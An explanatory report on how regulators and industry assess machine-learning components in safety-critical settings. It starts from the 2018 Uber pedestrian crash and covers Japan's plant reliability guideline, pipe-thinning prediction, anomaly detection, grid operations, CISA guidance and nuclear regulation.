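On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, states that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 71 km/h, so she was then roughly 110 metres away. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared after a one-second delay, it could have stopped in under 50 metres.

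Uber's self-driving car didn't brake for the pedestrian because its system failed to predict her path in time. The system classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her previous positions when predicting her path, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or move along the lane. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the system detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited another second because Uber had added a delay to prevent false alarms. The safety driver was looking at a phone.

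Tests of the learned detector alone could easily have missed this. The detector found her, which would count as a success in any recall figure that includes every detection. Searching for malfunctions would not have helped much either, because the tracking program and the delay both worked as designed.

ISO 21448 is aimed at this kind of failure. A pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk is foreseeable, and a few staged runs with a dummy and a bicycle would probably have exposed the problem. An independent assessor under UL 4600 would also have had good reason to ask about it. But neither standard existed at the time, and the investigators found Uber's own procedures for assessing safety risks inadequate. Even now, a company that left the scenario off its list could complete much of the paperwork either standard requires without discovering the fault.

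A train's fusion program also tracks objects over time, so it could fail in the same way when someone on the track crouches, stands up and lifts a bicycle. In staged runs, the railway should therefore count an encounter as a failure if the train does not brake in time, even if the detector found the person in every image.

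## Electric power and industrial plants: rules and trials

Plant owners often have time to check a model's output, because a corroding refinery pipe may take months to wear through, while a train's obstacle detector has only seconds to prevent a collision. Many plant models also only give information to staff. Japan's guideline for plants focuses on this kind of use.

### Japan's guideline for plants

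*Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, adapts the first edition of AIST's guideline to petroleum and chemical plants. FDMA sent the second edition of the plant guidelines to local fire authorities as advice, so it creates no legal duty.

The council wanted to help plants with ageing equipment and too few safety staff, but found that owners were reluctant to rely on AI. One owner explained that without a proper reliability assessment, the company could leave only unimportant equipment to AI, which may not need inspecting anyway.

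The guideline keeps AIST's three layers of quality but changes the table that sets the AI safety level. In shortened form:

| Worst expected harm | Output takes effect directly | A person confirms the output | Output only informs a person's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of ¥100 million or more | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | SIL assessment |
| Lesser injuries, or direct damage of ¥10 million or more | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | 0.2 |
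| Very minor injury, or less direct damage | SIL assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Very minor injury that the victim can easily avoid | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| None, or insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the SIL assessment, the plant must use a functional safety standard to work out how much risk reduction depends on the learned component. If the component needs no SIL, it gets AISL 0.2. If it needs SIL 1, it gets AISL 1, and the safety function must also conform to IEC 61508. If it needs SIL 2 or higher, the plant has to redesign the system.

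AIST is more lenient, because it discourages learned components only at AISL 3 and 4. The council based its stricter limit on international discussions as of March 2021 and said future revisions would follow the debate.

Many plants already use HAZOP, a method in which a team asks what would happen if, for example, a flow were higher, lower or absent. FDMA lists a clearer link to such methods as one of the main changes in the second edition. If HAZOP shows that the model neither causes a dangerous situation nor helps it spread, the plant doesn't need a new SIL assessment.

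### When a pipe is thinner than predicted

The guideline uses pipe-wall inspection as an example of how a hazard becomes a requirement. Many plants measure pipe walls at fixed intervals, from once a month to once a year depending on risk, so they may miss corrosion that speeds up between measurements or replace pipes that would have lasted much longer. In the example, a model predicts the current thickness from the pipe's material, contents, pressure and flow, and an engineer uses the prediction to decide whether to measure the wall.

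A prediction that is too thick is a safety error, because the engineer may leave a worn pipe in service until it leaks. One that is too thin only wastes money on unnecessary maintenance. The guideline therefore sets a separate limit for each direction. (One sentence of the English edition gets this the wrong way round and blames unnecessary maintenance on predictions that are too thick.)

Suppose a wall must be at least 5 mm thick, and the model's errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 mm. If engineers measured only when the prediction was 5 mm or less, they would overlook half of all pipes that were exactly at the limit. To overlook only 1% of them, they need a safety margin:

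measurement threshold = 5 + 2.33 × 0.3 ≈ 5.7 mm

About 16% of pipes with a sound 6 mm wall would then get an unnecessary measurement. A model with half the spread could use a threshold of 5.35 mm, and hardly any 6 mm pipes would be measured unnecessarily. Once the plant has fixed the safety limit, a more accurate model mainly saves money. The guideline leaves the figures to the owner and supplier, but for a SIL 1 component it suggests using that level's failure probability, 1% to 10% per demand, as a reference.

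The level depends on how much harm a leak could cause. In 2004, a pipe burst at the Mihama nuclear power station in Japan and killed five workers. Its wall had worn from 10 mm to 1.4 mm, and the worn section was missing from the inspection list. A pipe that could fail like this belongs in the top row of the table, so the plant needs a SIL assessment. If the assessment assigns the model SIL 2, the plant has to rely on the model less, for instance by measuring the pipe wall more often.

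The choice of column matters for leaks that could injure someone but not disable or kill them, because the right-hand column gives AISL 0.2 while the left-hand column requires a SIL assessment. The guideline puts the pipe model in the right-hand column because an engineer considers its prediction together with other sensor data. It uses the left-hand column for a similar model, which screens photographs of pipes for corrosion, because nobody inspects the pipes that model clears. Pipes that the first model predicts are thick enough may also get no closer attention, so putting it in the right-hand column is generous.

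Legally required inspections limit how long an error can last. According to the guideline, Japan's High Pressure Gas Safety Act requires a measurement once a year, so where the act applies, the model can replace only additional, voluntary measurements. If an annual measurement finds 6.2 mm, a pipe losing 0.1 mm a month reaches the 5 mm limit when the next measurement is due, but one losing 0.3 mm a month reaches it in four months. The plant has to rely on the model in the second case, which also has fewer past examples for the model to learn from.

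The guideline recommends restricting the model to one type of corrosion and considering local conditions such as salty air near the sea. Engineers should also compare the predictions with the actual condition of pipes they replace.

Plants may have little data for training a model. In a refinery project by the engineering company Yokogawa, the model learned from periodic measurements at 20 locations over two years. Even if the plant had measured every month, all 480 readings would have come from the same 20 locations. According to the council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), a second model uses the first one's estimates to predict the thickness 30 days ahead. If the first model overestimates the thickness by 0.4 mm, the forecast starts with that error.

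### Other uses in plants

Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC developed a model that grades corrosion where pipes rest on beams. It sorts photographs into "response required", "follow-up required" and "no problem". The companies kept their usual patrols, which can find corrosion that the model missed. If staff stopped checking the "no problem" cases, those outputs would take effect directly and move to the stricter left-hand column.

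Yokogawa's model predicts when a catalyst needs replacing, to help staff plan a shorter shutdown. It has requirements for how accurate and how early its predictions must be, but none for safety. The council accepts this for equipment whose safety depends on a separate system, because a wrong prediction then doesn't make the plant less safe.

At Seibu Oil, Chiyoda's model predicts what a sensor should read and detects deviations that might be early signs of trouble. The plant's alarm and shutdown systems remain separate. In the guideline's example of this use, a tentative AISL of 0.1 means developers must cover normal operation thoroughly but need not cover every kind of fault. The records therefore can't show how many faults the detector would miss.

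When a model suggests operating settings, such as temperatures and flow rates, a conventional program can reject values outside a safe range. As in AIST's guideline, such a program can lower the AISL by one grade, except where the table calls for a SIL assessment.

The guideline assesses each site separately, even if many plants use the same model and could have the same error in the same week. It accounts for these shared errors by treating the error as more frequent at each site. However, the table already assumes frequent errors, so the adjustment changes nothing unless the plant carries out a SIL assessment.

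Japan's National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE, 2022) has proposed using the guideline to judge new inspection technology. Applicants without field data would assess themselves using the guideline's record form. Those with field data would report how often the system was wrong, and out of how many cases. The number of cases is essential because no errors in 30 cases is much weaker evidence than no errors in 3,000.

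### The anomaly detector at Mikawa

The detector that Toshiba tested at the Mikawa power station also gives early warnings. It predicts what each sensor should read in normal operation, then looks for readings that differ from the prediction. Toshiba (2021) explains that changes in the plant's output cause large, slow changes in many sensor readings, while a vibrating pump or a local temperature change causes small, fast changes in only a few. Toshiba designed a separate neural network for each pattern, so that large changes in output would not hide small signs of trouble.

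Suppose a bearing normally runs at 55 °C at half power and 65 °C at full power, and a conventional alarm sounds at 80 °C. A reading of 58 °C at half power would not set off the alarm, but the detector can flag it because the reading is 3 °C above normal for that power level.

This comparison becomes unreliable when the normal temperature changes. Such a change can cause false alerts, and it can also hide a fault. If an overhaul leaves the bearing running 2 °C cooler, a fault that adds 3 °C looks like a deviation of only 1 °C and may go unnoticed.

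Staff at Mikawa therefore decide whether an alert calls for maintenance and whether the model needs rebuilding. The two cases are easy to confuse because a slowly developing fault and a new normal state can produce the same readings.

Toshiba's published results are encouraging but limited. On a public dataset from a small-scale water system, the method improved detection accuracy by 12% over earlier methods. In another test, it found signs of trouble 6.8 days earlier than a trained operator could. Toshiba's announcement doesn't name the plant in that test or give the number of faults or false alerts. A buyer needs the false-alert rate because a detector that raises alerts constantly will also be early. Taguchi, Naito and colleagues (2025), including some from Mikawa's operator, have since evaluated the method on power plant data in *Performance Evaluation of Multivariate Time Series Anomaly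 Detection by Two-Stage Autoencoder*.

Other detectors have moved beyond trials. Cook (2026), in *IHI's MEDICUS NAVI System Begins Operation at Kobelco Power Facility*, reports full deployment at the Kobe power plant. Its steam-leak detection builds on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a combination of readings is. For two sensors whose readings are a and b standard deviations from their averages, with correlation r:

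D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) ÷ (1 − r²)

Suppose the flow of water into a boiler and the flow of steam out of it have a correlation of 0.9. If both are one standard deviation above average, D² is about 1.1, which is normal. If the water flow is one standard deviation above average and the steam flow is one below, D² is 20, which may indicate a leak. Checking each sensor's range separately would miss this, because each reading is only one standard deviation from its average.

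### Forecasts, advice and control on the grid

On the electricity grid, the risk from an error depends on how much time people have to correct it. They have hours if the error is in a forecast, perhaps minutes if it is in advice to a control room, and a fraction of a second if it is in automatic protection.

Demand forecasts resemble the pipe model, because forecasting too low threatens supply and forecasting too high costs money. Suppose an operator has 500 MW in reserve. If demand is 300 MW above the forecast, the reserve covers it, but if demand is 700 MW above, the operator is 200 MW short. If demand is below the forecast, the operator has paid for generation it didn't need.

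Average accuracy can therefore favour the wrong model. For example, one model's forecasts might always be 200 MW too low, while another's are usually 100 MW too low but 800 MW too low on ten cold evenings a year. The second has the smaller average error, but only its errors are large enough to exhaust the reserve. A grid operator should set a separate limit on large underestimates and test models against it using data from unusual periods, such as the lockdowns of 2020.

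*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations*, a 2024 white paper from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, treats AI as support for human operators, not a replacement for them. This protects the grid only if the operators have time to judge the AI's advice. If a line can carry an overload for 15 minutes and checking a proposal takes three minutes, an operator can check at most five proposals, and fewer if carrying one out also takes time. A power-flow solver can speed up part of the checking.

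AI4REALNET, an EU research project on electricity, rail and air traffic, studies several ways of dividing work between people and AI. AI can advise a person who makes every decision, people and AI can learn from each other, or AI can act by itself under human supervision. The project uses simulators, which let researchers repeat rare emergencies safely. Good results in simulation would justify a trial in which the AI only advises, but not direct control of a live grid.

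Automatic control is the hardest use to justify. Protective relays disconnect a damaged line long before anyone could confirm the decision. A learned component can adjust equipment within limits that conventional software enforces, and formal verification can sometimes prove that the component's outputs stay within them. If the component itself decides when to disconnect a line, missing a fault can destroy equipment, and disconnecting a healthy line can overload neighbouring ones.

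North American utilities are also developing a shared way to assess such uses. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* describes SAFERai.power, an initiative led by the research institute EPRI. It has more than 25 founding members, including NERC and the grid operators PJM and MISO. The members plan to produce a risk framework that covers failure modes and levels of autonomy, an open-source assessment toolkit, and templates for recording evidence.

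The templates are for both the supplier and the utility. This helps because a supplier may know how a forecasting model performed elsewhere, but only the utility knows how much reserve it holds and what its operators do when the forecast looks wrong. The framework will be much more useful if its tiers come with specific tests, as AIST's levels do.

### Language models and access to control systems

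In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and networks that control physical equipment, such as valves and circuit breakers. Under the guidance, operators should understand AI's risks, use AI only where it has a clear benefit, set up governance and testing, maintain human oversight, and have a safe way to operate when the AI fails.

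It advises that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these systems. A language model can produce a convincing but false answer, and nobody can list every question it might get. The model could still help an engineer find the right page in a manual, provided the engineer reads the page before acting. Letting the same model decide whether to override a shutdown would be a very different use, even if the question were the same.

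The agencies also want operators to limit the connections that AI adds to control networks. A plant can send copies of its sensor readings to an anomaly detector without letting the detector send commands back. An attacker who took over the detector could then suppress its alerts or create false ones, but couldn't use it to open a valve. The plant would still need its conventional alarms, since staff might assume that nothing is wrong when the detector sends no alerts.

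### Nuclear power

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper bases the scrutiny an AI system needs on the consequences if it fails and how independently it acts. A model that controls reactor cooling ranks much higher on both than one that sorts maintenance reports. The paper offers principles and does not approve particular uses. The US regulator has also had its existing guidance reviewed to find where it doesn't fit AI.

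The two factors resemble the rows and columns of the Japanese plant table, but nuclear plants require more caution about relying on human confirmation as a safeguard. An operator may have time to question a prediction of pipe wear, but much less time during a reactor emergency, when many alarms may sound at once.

Practice in Japan is cautious too. *Development of Pipe Wall Thinning Prediction Method Using AI*, a 2026 conference abstract by Fukuhara, states that AI has not yet been applied to systems directly related to safety, such as those that operate, monitor, control or protect nuclear plants. The industry increasingly uses AI for surrounding work, including designing piping, detecting early signs of equipment trouble and analyzing information. Predicting pipe wear counts as surrounding work here, but the Mihama accident shows that a mistake in choosing which pipes to inspect can be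 fatal.

### What learned components may do now

No authority has a single list of approved uses. The positions described here allow roughly the following:

| Function | Current position |
|---|---|
| Predicting wear, screening photographs or giving early warnings in a plant | Accepted in Japan's plant guideline, with a level based on harm and human involvement |
| Suggesting plant settings | Accepted in the same guideline, preferably with conventional limits |
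| Safety function at SIL 1 in a plant | Possible under the same guideline, if the function also conforms to IEC 61508 |
| Safety function at SIL 2 or higher in a plant | Ruled out by the same guideline |
| Advising grid operators | Supported by NERC's white paper, with people making the decisions |
| Safety decisions by a language model in a control system | Advised against by CISA and its partners |
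| Control or protection of a nuclear plant | Not yet in use in Japan, and subject to the greatest scrutiny under the joint regulators' paper |

Even SIL 1 may be unachievable in practice, because a supplier would need records that meet AIST's level 3 and evidence that the function conforms to IEC 61508, and that evidence is hard to provide for a trained model. Most plant owners would find it easier to keep the conventional shutdown system and use the learned component to decide where staff should look first.
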